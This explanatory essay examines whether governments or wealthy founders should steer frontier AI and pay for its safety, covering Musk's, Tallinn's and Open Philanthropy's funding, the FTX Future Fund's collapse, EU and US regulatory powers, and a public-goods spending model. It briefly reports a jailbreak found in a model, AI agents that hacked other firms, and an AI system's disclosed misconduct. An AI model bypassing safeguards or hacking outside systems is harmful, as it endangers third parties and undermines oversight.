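# Governments or private founders: who should steer frontier AI and pay for its safety

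## What it means to steer frontier AI, and who can do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. To steer it is to influence what those companies build, how fast and under what conditions. Since about 2014, several rich technology founders have warned that such models could do catastrophic harm. They have asked governments for regulation and, where no rules followed, have themselves paid for safety work, meaning research, testing and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Governments began to act later, and unevenly. People still disagree about whether governments or founders should steer frontier AI, and about who should pay to make it safe.

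The simplest case is a founder who believes AI may be catastrophic, whose government has passed no law about it, and who has billions to spend. Jaan Tallinn comes close, although he is Estonian and the European Union does have an AI law. Tallinn co-founded the internet telephone service Skype and in 2021 led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies. His stake is reportedly worth about $18 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*). In early December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC that no government had understood what could happen in the near future if AI stayed unregulated. He called for a moratorium on training further models, during which people could keep using the existing ones (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction*).

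Tallinn can hire researchers, fund campaigners and found institutes, and he has co-founded two. He can also press Anthropic's managers as an investor, but at the valuations reported in 2026 he owns only one or two percent of the company, too little to order it to stop training. If he sold his shares, someone else would own them and the training would continue. If he persuaded Anthropic to stop, its rivals could carry on with one fewer competitor. Only law can bind a company that refuses to stop, so Tallinn asks governments for help despite holding $18 billion in AI shares.

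### The position in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest publicly available models, are all private-sector companies. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2024, according to Stanford figures cited in an essay on AI governance by IGCC, a University of California institute on global conflict. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

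The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills that were under consideration in early December, and none had become law.

Private fortunes made from AI now exceed any earlier budget for safety work. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. In *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) calculate that this stake would be worth $100 billion at a hypothetical $2 trillion valuation, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. However, much of this wealth exists only as a share price, and a public benefit fund need not spend its money on AI safety.

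### Some terms

Which models count as frontier AI changes over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two colleagues proposed that developers register their most advanced models with the government. They suggested a threshold just beyond GPT-4. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that this threshold marked the limit of the government's knowledge and was not an estimate of where danger begins. By June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 was a frontier model. Safety work includes trying to break a model's safeguards, which Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours doing in the weeks before Fable 5's launch.

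An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that produced it. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's records. The harm falls on the hospital and its patients, while the developer keeps the subscription fee. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, classes the most consequential risks of advanced AI as externalities, including threats to national security and large-scale social disruption. It argues that markets handle these risks poorly because competition pushes companies to move fast and underinvest in safety.

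A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from, so each person gains by letting others pay for it. A published method for detecting deception in a model would be a public good. Every developer could use it without having helped fund it, so each would have a reason to wait for another to pay. Externalities and public goods together explain why companies left to themselves would probably do too little safety work, but not whether a donor or a government should make up the difference.

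Accountability means having to give reasons to people who can impose a consequence if the reasons are bad. A company faces a fine under the EU's AI Act if it gives the regulator misleading information about its model, but may face only criticism if it publishes a misleading blog post.

### Paying for research, and owning the company

Steering frontier AI can involve at least five kinds of power: paying for research, owning or directing a company, inspecting models, making binding rules, and running development as a state project. Arguments about billionaires and AI often treat these as one, although a person can have a lot of one kind and none of the others.

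Founders, foundations, companies and governments all pay for research. A funder can hold a grant recipient to the terms of the grant, but the developer of the model under study has no obligation to the funder, even to provide access. This matters more in AI than in most fields. A researcher who wants to test a car or a medical device can buy one and take it apart. Academic researchers cannot reproduce the largest AI models in their own laboratories, Hadfield points out, and trade secrets and confidentiality agreements cover much of how companies build them. A donor can therefore pay for excellent researchers who never see what they most need to study. A donor can also pay for efforts to persuade people, but those people can ignore them.

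Owners and directors have much stronger control, but only over their own company. They can decide not to release a model, and their employees must go along or leave. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release because it judged the model's ability to find security holes in software too dangerous. It gave access to 12 launch partners and then to about 40 more companies so that they could repair their systems first. An essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, welcomed the choice but called it alarming that a government had to rely on a company's goodwill. Anthropic's directors could have decided to release the model, and their choice did not bind OpenAI or Google.

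Owning part of a company gives an investor much less power to steer it. Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's newly launched Fable 5. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary. Fable 5 had been on sale for only two days by then, so the episode is poor evidence of how Anthropic would have treated an investor who gave it more time. But it does give a fair idea of an investor's options. Amazon could report the flaw to Anthropic and to the government, but it was the government that took the model off the market.

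### Inspecting models

An inspector from outside the company tests a model or examines the safeguards around it. In the United States, this inspection is voluntary. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order under which federal officials can vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Newsday reported that developers take part voluntarily. Inspectors may learn a great deal this way, but developers can stop answering questions if they object to them.

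Hadfield finds it striking that the United States, which registers cars, pesticides, medical devices and share offerings, has no registration regime for AI models. Governments mostly know only what companies have chosen to disclose about these systems. Under her proposal, developers would report the size of a model, its training data, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of, with penalties for fraud or omissions. The register would set no safety standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work. Because of this requirement, suspending a model's registration would quickly cut it off from its lawful customers.

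Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has had the legal power to demand information from providers and evaluate their models directly, with access that can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Providers that refuse face fines. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. However, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool of choice.

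### Making binding rules

The fullest American example so far of law binding an unwilling frontier company began the day after Jassy's call. On Friday 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor and that other public models could do the same things. Just after 5 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get government approval before offering Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, on pain of civil and criminal penalties. The company could not effectively check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everybody.

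Anthropic obeyed an order that it thought mistaken. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it disputed the evidence and announced its compliance. It did not wait for a court to decide whether the order was lawful, which was far from clear. Lutnick most likely relied on a 2018 export control act, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). That act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic still complied with this doubtful legal threat in under five hours, whereas the same officials' demand earlier that day had led only to an argument.

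The same episode showed that law has a limit too. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security experts replied that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix is known. A government can order a company to withdraw a product, but finding a fix takes research that somebody has to pay for. Private funding would therefore remain useful even under a strict regulator.

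The European Union's powers over frontier AI come from a law written for that purpose. In serious cases the AI Office can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The scope of these powers is still disputed. The office was reported in October to be investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, and lawyers disagreed about whether the law covers such cases, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

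The US government has mostly relied on companies' promises. In September, six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump on controls and outside auditing. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that broke it would not be breaking any law. Weeks later, after Anthropic disclosed misconduct by one of its AI systems, the White House task force on AI declared that reporting such incidents was "not optional". Federal officials have no frontier AI statute to cite, so to enforce that, they would have to use an older law, as Lutnick did in June.

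The two companies with the most to lose say they want firmer rules. Anthropic's June statement supports a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. In a blueprint for federal rules from the same month, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules. Neither company would write the statute, though, and it is easier to endorse a law in general than to accept a particular one.

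### Running development as a state project

A government could also build frontier AI itself, or take over a company that does. It would then decide what to train and when to stop as an employer, without having to regulate an outside company, though its authority would still end at its borders. None of the leading models comes from a government laboratory today, but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* takes the possibility seriously, arguing that a company which declares its own model too dangerous to release has made the model a matter of state. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested giving the US government 5 percent of the company through a sovereign wealth fund. That stake would give the Treasury a share of the profits but would not give the government control of the company.

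### Four questions for anyone who holds power

Founders, directors, inspectors and ministers can all make bad decisions about AI. Four questions help in judging how much that should worry everyone else:

1. Who can remove them?
2. What must they disclose?
3. Who can overrule a mistake?
4. Who bears the cost if they are wrong?

The June order is a useful test case because, at first look, it seems to be the accountable kind of power. Its greatest strength is that the officials who hold that power can be removed, whereas nobody can remove Tallinn from control of his own fortune. The president can dismiss a commerce secretary, and voters can vote out a president's party.

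The order does badly on disclosure. The government published neither the text nor its reasons, and the public learned of the order from Anthropic, the company that received it. Anthropic complained that even its own copy gave no specific details of the security concern. The voluntary vetting scheme raised the same problem, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework behind it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Secrecy can be justified in some cases. Hadfield would keep the contents of her register confidential, as tax returns are, since its purpose is to inform the state. But the case for hiding the rules by which officials judge a company is much weaker than the case for protecting the company's trade secrets.

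A court might have overruled the order if Anthropic had sued. Instead, the Commerce Department ended it on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. If this was a correction, the department was correcting its own decision, after private talks with Anthropic.

Anthropic lost sales, and its customers lost a product that the company described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If officials had not intervened and the jailbreak had proved serious, the harm would have fallen on the victims of cyberattacks, perhaps including banks. A donor who backs a useless research project mostly wastes their own money, whereas a founder who builds a dangerous model, or an official who wrongly allows one, mostly puts other people at risk.

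## 2014–2022: founders and foundations start paying for safety work

In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told MIT students that AI was probably the biggest threat to human existence. He was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level", according to *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER is one of the two institutes Tallinn co-founded, and Musk was an adviser to it. CBS News reported that in June of that year Musk had said he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology and not for profit.

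*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that Musk went to the president only after a shareholding and a seat on a company's safety council had both failed to give him influence. He had invested $5 million in DeepMind, a young AI company, to keep an eye on it after its co-founder Demis Hassabis warned him that machines might one day surpass people and dispose of them. When Google moved to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013, Musk tried to raise money to stop the sale because he thought Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take the danger seriously. He failed, but Page agreed to create a safety council with Musk as a member. It met once, and Musk decided it was worthless.

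Musk says he used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to encourage AI regulation, not to promote his companies (Fortune, 2023). Isaacson dates the meeting to May 2015. Fortune mentions a dinner in San Francisco that February, which may or may not be the same occasion. Musk concluded that Obama "got it" but was not going to do anything about it. All of this rests on Musk's own recollection.

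### Why Musk wanted rules before a disaster

Musk made his fullest public argument to a meeting of US state governors on 15 July 2017. He told them that regulation normally begins after a lot of bad things have happened and the public has protested, and that setting up an agency then takes years. He accepted that this slow process had been tolerable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because each accident harmed some people but left society intact to learn from it, whereas he thought AI might leave no one able to learn. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk warns AI is a 'fundamental risk'* has the longer quotations.

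Musk's argument for early regulation holds if the first serious AI accident is also the last. If smaller accidents come first, they will warn regulators as accidents usually do, and the case for acting early is the more modest one that agencies take a long time to build. Musk also did not mention in the speech that officials who write rules before any harm has occurred must guess what the harm will be.

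Musk came closer to answering that three weeks later. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and several roboticists had criticised the speech, and on a Tesla earnings call Musk denied wanting to stop AI development. He wanted government to gain "insight" before deciding on rules, according to Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. Hadfield later proposed much the same thing, a register of models with no safety standard attached.

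Musk, by then co-chair of OpenAI, gave the governors a second argument, which holds however large the first accident is. He said that if a company pauses to check its work, its shareholders will tell it that a competitor is moving faster, so regulators have to impose the pause on "all the teams in the game" (quoted in Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*).

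### The Future of Life Institute's grants

In January 2015, three months after his remarks at MIT, Musk committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit co-founded by Tallinn. He was responding to an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", and did not wait to see whether governments would act. The letter's signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015).

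The Future of Life Institute asked applicants for a short summary, a rough budget and a CV. Its *AI grant results* (2015) reports about 300 applications seeking a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals. Outside experts then assessed these confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them. Musk did not pick the winners. The institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) excluded work meant to make AI more capable, and favoured projects too speculative or too long-term for the National Science Foundation (NSF) or for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

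In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million over up to three years. Three projects developed ways for machines to learn what people want from their behaviour. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, studied how a system could detect that it was failing to handle a new situation. Other grants went to economics, law and policy, including $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control and $1.5 million for a joint research centre at Oxford and Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

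AI safety was still a small field in 2015. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that a joint grant of about £1 million would make Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human machines.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, contributed $1,186,000 of the $7 million. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without this contribution. After a year, six of those eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Of all 37, Open Philanthropy's programme officer Daniel Dewey thought four were particularly likely to help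 the field grow and nine more were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself.

The institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the round and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Papers and workshops are a poor measure of safety, and Open Philanthropy did not rely on them. It had grown more worried about applicants who relabel their existing research as safety work without changing it. If many of the 300 applicants were doing that, the $100 million they asked for overstates how much real safety work needed funding. But many of the funded projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than the reviewers would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

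According to the review, Open Philanthropy, a second donor, considered contributing largely because it hoped to take part in the selection. One of its scientific advisers, Dario Amodei, joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believes, though it is not certain, that these proposals would have been eliminated without him. Peer review limited the donors' influence, but Open Philanthropy, which supplied about a sixth of the money, still noticeably affected who received it.

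### Altman's two plans

Sam Altman, who was then running the start-up funder Y Combinator, published his own case for regulation in early 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Machine intelligence, part 2* proposed what to do about it, and is more specific than most of what founders wrote in those years.

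In his first plan, Altman wanted a new US agency to regulate AI, because he thought the existing government had lost the technology industry's trust. He wanted similar rules in every other country. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without disclosing how they had built them. Past a certain level of capability, the law might confine development to computers with no network connection, require a human to approve each round of self-improvement, and have outsiders review parts of the code. Altman doubted that any of this would prevent more than accidental errors. He also wanted government to provide "lots of funding" for groups that complied, above all for safety research.

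He expected such rules to be effective because most investors and large companies do not want to break major laws. He also expected the work to involve American companies, and thought their lead was too large for a little regulation to erase.

Altman emailed Musk his second plan on the evening of 25 May 2015. The thread is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages released during Musk's later lawsuit and in OpenAI's replies to it. Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI under Y Combinator, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. He said the project would comply with all regulation and support it aggressively. Musk thought the idea was probably worth a conversation.

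A month later Altman sent Musk the details, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Five people would govern the lab: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Moskovitz and Altman. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and where it was unclear what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Altman also proposed holding back a letter about regulation until the lab was under way, then releasing it with or without Musk's name.

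In his blog posts that spring, Altman had wanted government to set conditions for everybody, but in that June exchange he was ready to build first and ask for the conditions afterwards. If Isaacson has the date of the Obama meeting right, the attempt to get the president to act lasted a few weeks at most.

### The argument for a safer builder

The reasoning behind OpenAI has persuaded a good many people since, so it helps to set out its steps:

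1. Nobody can prevent advanced AI from being built.
2. Whoever builds it first will have great influence over how it turns out.
3. Google is likely to be first, and cannot be trusted with it.
4. A lab that cares more about safety could get there before Google, or at least alongside it.

In his email, Altman gave no argument for the first step, the claim that nobody can stop AI from being developed. He also didn't need such a strong claim. His blog posts had aimed to slow careless developers and help careful ones, which can be worth doing even if the technology can't be stopped altogether.

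Musk's basis for the third step was a personal quarrel with Page. At his birthday party in 2013, Musk told Page that machines might replace humanity. Page asked why that would matter if the machines were conscious too, then accused him of bias towards his own species. It is reasonable to worry about a man with those views controlling the most powerful technology in the world. But Musk feared DeepMind more than any other part of Google, and Hassabis of DeepMind had first persuaded him that AI was dangerous. By February 2016 Musk was writing to colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

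The second and fourth steps are hard to reconcile with another of the founders' beliefs. Isaacson reports that Musk and Altman decided over dinner that many competing AI systems, each a check on the others, would be safer than a few under corporate control. If they were right, it matters less who is first, but those checks would come too late if the first builder gained a decisive lead.

The largest gap in the argument is that it assumes a new competitor will not make everyone else hurry, which the founders never state in the emails. They had evidence on this almost at once. On the day of OpenAI's announcement in December 2015, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new lab's staff, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk that OpenAI needed the best AI results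 every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage", according to emails published in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Three days later, Musk told the governors that competition was forcing companies to go too fast.

None of this proves that OpenAI made the world less safe. Without it, Google might have had the field nearly to itself, and might or might not have used its lead to go slowly. A safety-minded entrant is worth having only if the benefit of its holding part of the lead outweighs the harm from a faster race. Nobody on the thread in 2015 tried to estimate either.

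A different objection came from outside, days after the announcement, when the blogger Scott Alexander questioned the founders' plan to publish their research freely in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). Sutskever summarised the worry for his colleagues, writing that if capabilities jump suddenly and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, openness helps an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. He conceded that it would make sense to become less open as the technology got closer. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

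### What the billion dollars came to

OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in commitments. The donors included Musk, Altman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. Altman and Greg Brockman, the lab's technology chief, had meant to raise $100 million, but Musk pushed for $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

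The money that arrived was much closer to the original plan than to the billion dollars pledged. According to OpenAI's March 2024 account, the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or roughly $135 million in total. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI failed in May 2026 because he had filed it too late. The announcement had not been false, since it warned that the lab would spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in its first few years, but the researchers who joined had no way to collect the rest.

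By late 2017, OpenAI's leaders and Musk had agreed that the lab needed a for-profit arm. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and the post of chief executive. While they argued about it, he withheld his funding, and Hoffman paid for salaries and operations instead. This is OpenAI's account, written by people Musk was suing. If it is accurate, Musk's donations gave him considerable leverage for as long as the non-profit needed the next instalment.

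Another donor could cover the salaries, but not the computers. In his July 2017 email, Sutskever asked to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $18 million over the next year, including running costs. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially each year after that, and thought the whole project might need less than $10 billion in hardware. That forecast is now out of date, since Amazon alone has invested more than that in Anthropic, but the sum was still far more than OpenAI's donors had given. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm so it could take investors' money.

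### Open Philanthropy and Tallinn

Safety research was still cheap enough for donors to fund, and after 2015 two of them paid for much of it. Open Philanthropy had grown out of a partnership between Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support*, it had named global catastrophic risks, including advanced AI, as one of its priorities.

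Open Philanthropy's grants soon far exceeded the Future of Life Institute's round. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start a centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years and received a seat on the board. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises US officials on AI policy. Because single grants were this large, yearly totals depend mostly on whether a very large commitment fell in that year and whether one counts commitments or payments.

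Of the three grants, Berkeley's funded academic research and Georgetown's funded advice to government. The OpenAI grant came with a vote at a company building frontier models, which is a form of ownership power even though the money was given as charity.

Tallinn gave through several channels, chiefly the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 and asks a group of recommenders to score applicants before he and other donors decide. He pledged that each year from 2020 to 2024 he would give at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. For 2022 that came to about $20 million, and by his own published accounts he gave about $23 million, slightly more than the year before. Not all of it went to AI. The formula was public, so anyone could check whether he had kept his pledge, but a fall in ether's price would reduce the amount he owed.

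A research group that wanted more than a small grant in these years therefore had very few places to go. The people involved also overlapped. Amodei, who sat on the 2015 review panel for Open Philanthropy, and Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, had both commented on drafts of Altman's posts on regulation. Karnofsky took the seat on OpenAI's board. Amodei went to work at OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, whose first large investment round was led by Tallinn. Any small field has some overlap like this, but it meant that a group whose ideas failed to convince this circle had little chance of a second opinion.

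### Public money in the same years

Governments spent much more on AI than these donors did, but mostly on work other than safety. In its budget for 2020, the White House asked Congress for nearly $1 billion for non-defence AI research of every kind. How much of that was safety work depends on the definition. The Future of Life Institute's own list of suitable topics included computer security and software verification (proving that a program meets its specification), both of which public agencies had funded for decades. Governments easily outspent the donors if safety includes such work, but the donors spent more for most of the period if it means only research on keeping very advanced AI under control.

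The private grants may have led to some public funding. Russell argued for wording similar to the institute's in an NSF call for research on self-monitoring systems. DARPA started a programme on explainable AI, and Open Philanthropy thought publicity around the grants might have contributed to it, though it had no specific evidence. The NSF contact seems to have come partly from the open letter, which cost very little, so the case for crediting the $7 million in grants with the public funding is weak.

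The United States got a dedicated programme only in 2023, when the NSF offered about $20 million for research on safe machine-learning systems. Open Philanthropy supplied part of the money.

### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the shortage of funders seemed to be over. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised to give away most of his fortune, and in February his foundation launched the Future Fund. It aimed to spend at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. That was nearly twenty times what the Future of Life Institute had awarded in 2015, though the total covered pandemic prevention and other causes as well as AI.

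The fund was designed to move quickly. Besides running an open call, it gave more than 100 people budgets from which they could recommend grants, so a researcher could get money through one well-placed acquaintance. This let more people choose grants, but all of the money still came from one source.

FTX collapsed in November. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding his customers.

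Grantees who had not yet been paid lost their grants, including some who had hired staff or left jobs because they were promised the money. Open Philanthropy invited those working in its areas to apply to it instead, which rescued some projects and made the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Grantees who had already been paid could have to return the money. American bankruptcy law lets an insolvent company's estate reclaim certain payments from the two years before it failed, including payments for which the company got nothing of comparable value. That covers gifts almost by definition, even if the recipient acted honestly.

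The Alignment Research Center, a small research group, gave back its $1.25 million, saying the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, a British and American charity group that housed several organisations in the field, agreed to pay back $26.8 million. In 2023 FTX's bankruptcy estate went to court for information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received.

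FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. In 2024 its bankruptcy estate sold those shares for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors.

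## Why one rich donor might pay for safety when a government does not

By the end of 2022, a few donors were paying for most of the research on keeping very advanced AI under control, although everyone stood to benefit if it worked. Economists have a standard explanation for similar patterns in military alliances and international organisations.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the more people share a public good, the less reason each of them has to pay for it. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary entry that restates the argument, begins with a group of identical people. Anyone who spends money on the common interest gets back a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Very large groups therefore need taxes, or something that works like a tax, such as compulsory union membership.

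In an unequal group, the member who values the good most may find it worth buying some alone. Everyone else then gets that amount free, which is already more than they would have bought, so they add nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

Andreoni (1988) extended this result in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, finding that as an economy grows, the share of people who contribute to a public good shrinks towards zero, and in the limit only the richest give. He took this as a sign that the theory describes ordinary charity badly, but it describes AI safety funding rather better. According to estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), 13 funders expect to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting, and more than half of it comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

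### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that without any safety work the chance of an AI disaster is 5 percent, and that spending a total of g on safety lowers it to

R · exp(−g/k)

where R is the original 5 percent and k is $1 billion. The first billion dollars brings the risk down from 5 percent to 1.8 percent, and the second to 0.7 percent. Each further billion removes 63 percent of whatever risk remains, so the early money does most of the work.

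Let V be the value that a payer puts on avoiding the disaster. A V of $100 billion means that the payer would give $1 billion to take one percentage point off the risk. It does not mean that the payer owns $100 billion. A sensible payer goes on spending until the last dollar reduces their expected loss by exactly one dollar. An extra dollar reduces it by (VR/k) · exp(−g/k), and setting that equal to 1 gives

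g = k · ln(VR/k)

with a remaining risk of k/V.

| Who decides | V | Spending | Remaining risk | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | – | 0 | 5% | $1,000 billion |
| One donor | $100 billion | $1.6 billion | 1% | $200 billion |
| Society as a whole | $20 trillion | $6.9 billion | 0.005% | $1 billion |

The donor removes four fifths of the risk by spending less than a quarter of what society ought to spend. This leaves an expected loss of $200 billion, and another $5.3 billion of spending would remove nearly all of it. The donor stops because most of that loss would fall on other people, and V includes their losses only to the extent that the donor cares about them.

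Anyone whose V is below k/R, which is $20 billion, gives nothing. If 330 million people share the $20 trillion equally, avoiding the disaster is worth about $60,000 to each of them, and the first dollar any one of them gives buys that person three millionths of a dollar's worth of safety. That person would be right to keep the dollar but vote for a tax.

A second donor who is just as worried wants the same total as the first, $1.6 billion, so the two split that amount instead of adding to it. If they agreed to act as a single payer with a V of $200 billion, they would spend $2.3 billion.

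On these numbers, a government that acted for the whole society would pay $6.9 billion without prompting. It would pay nothing only if its officials put the risk below 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000. In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, Lee makes a similar argument from real budgets, that a country that spends 8,000 times less on AI alignment than on its military must believe the risk is 8,000 times smaller. A commenter replied that a democracy can spend this way without anyone believing that, because military spending rewards constituents and preserves the status quo, which makes it far easier for politicians to agree on. This seems the better explanation, since governments do not set spending by adding up their citizens' stakes. Much of the benefit of safety research would also go to foreigners, who cannot vote for it.

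### How much safety a dollar buys

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers what a whole society should pay. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up roughly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

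Jones's model uses the same exponential curve as the worked example but adds a floor, because some of the risk may be impossible to remove at any price. In his baseline case, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In about a third of the runs, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did too little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these results. Counting one future generation, the same size as the present population, raises the baseline answer to 29.5 percent.

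One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, far more than the $6.9 billion in the worked example. Most of the gap comes from k, which is about $42 trillion rather than $1 billion if a year's GDP removes only half of the removable risk. Even the most favourable value that Jones considers puts k above $6 trillion. The value of life explains little of the gap. Valuing each of 340 million Americans at $10 million raises V from $20 trillion to $3.4 quadrillion, a factor of 170, but the best spending depends on the logarithm of V and so rises only to about $12 billion.

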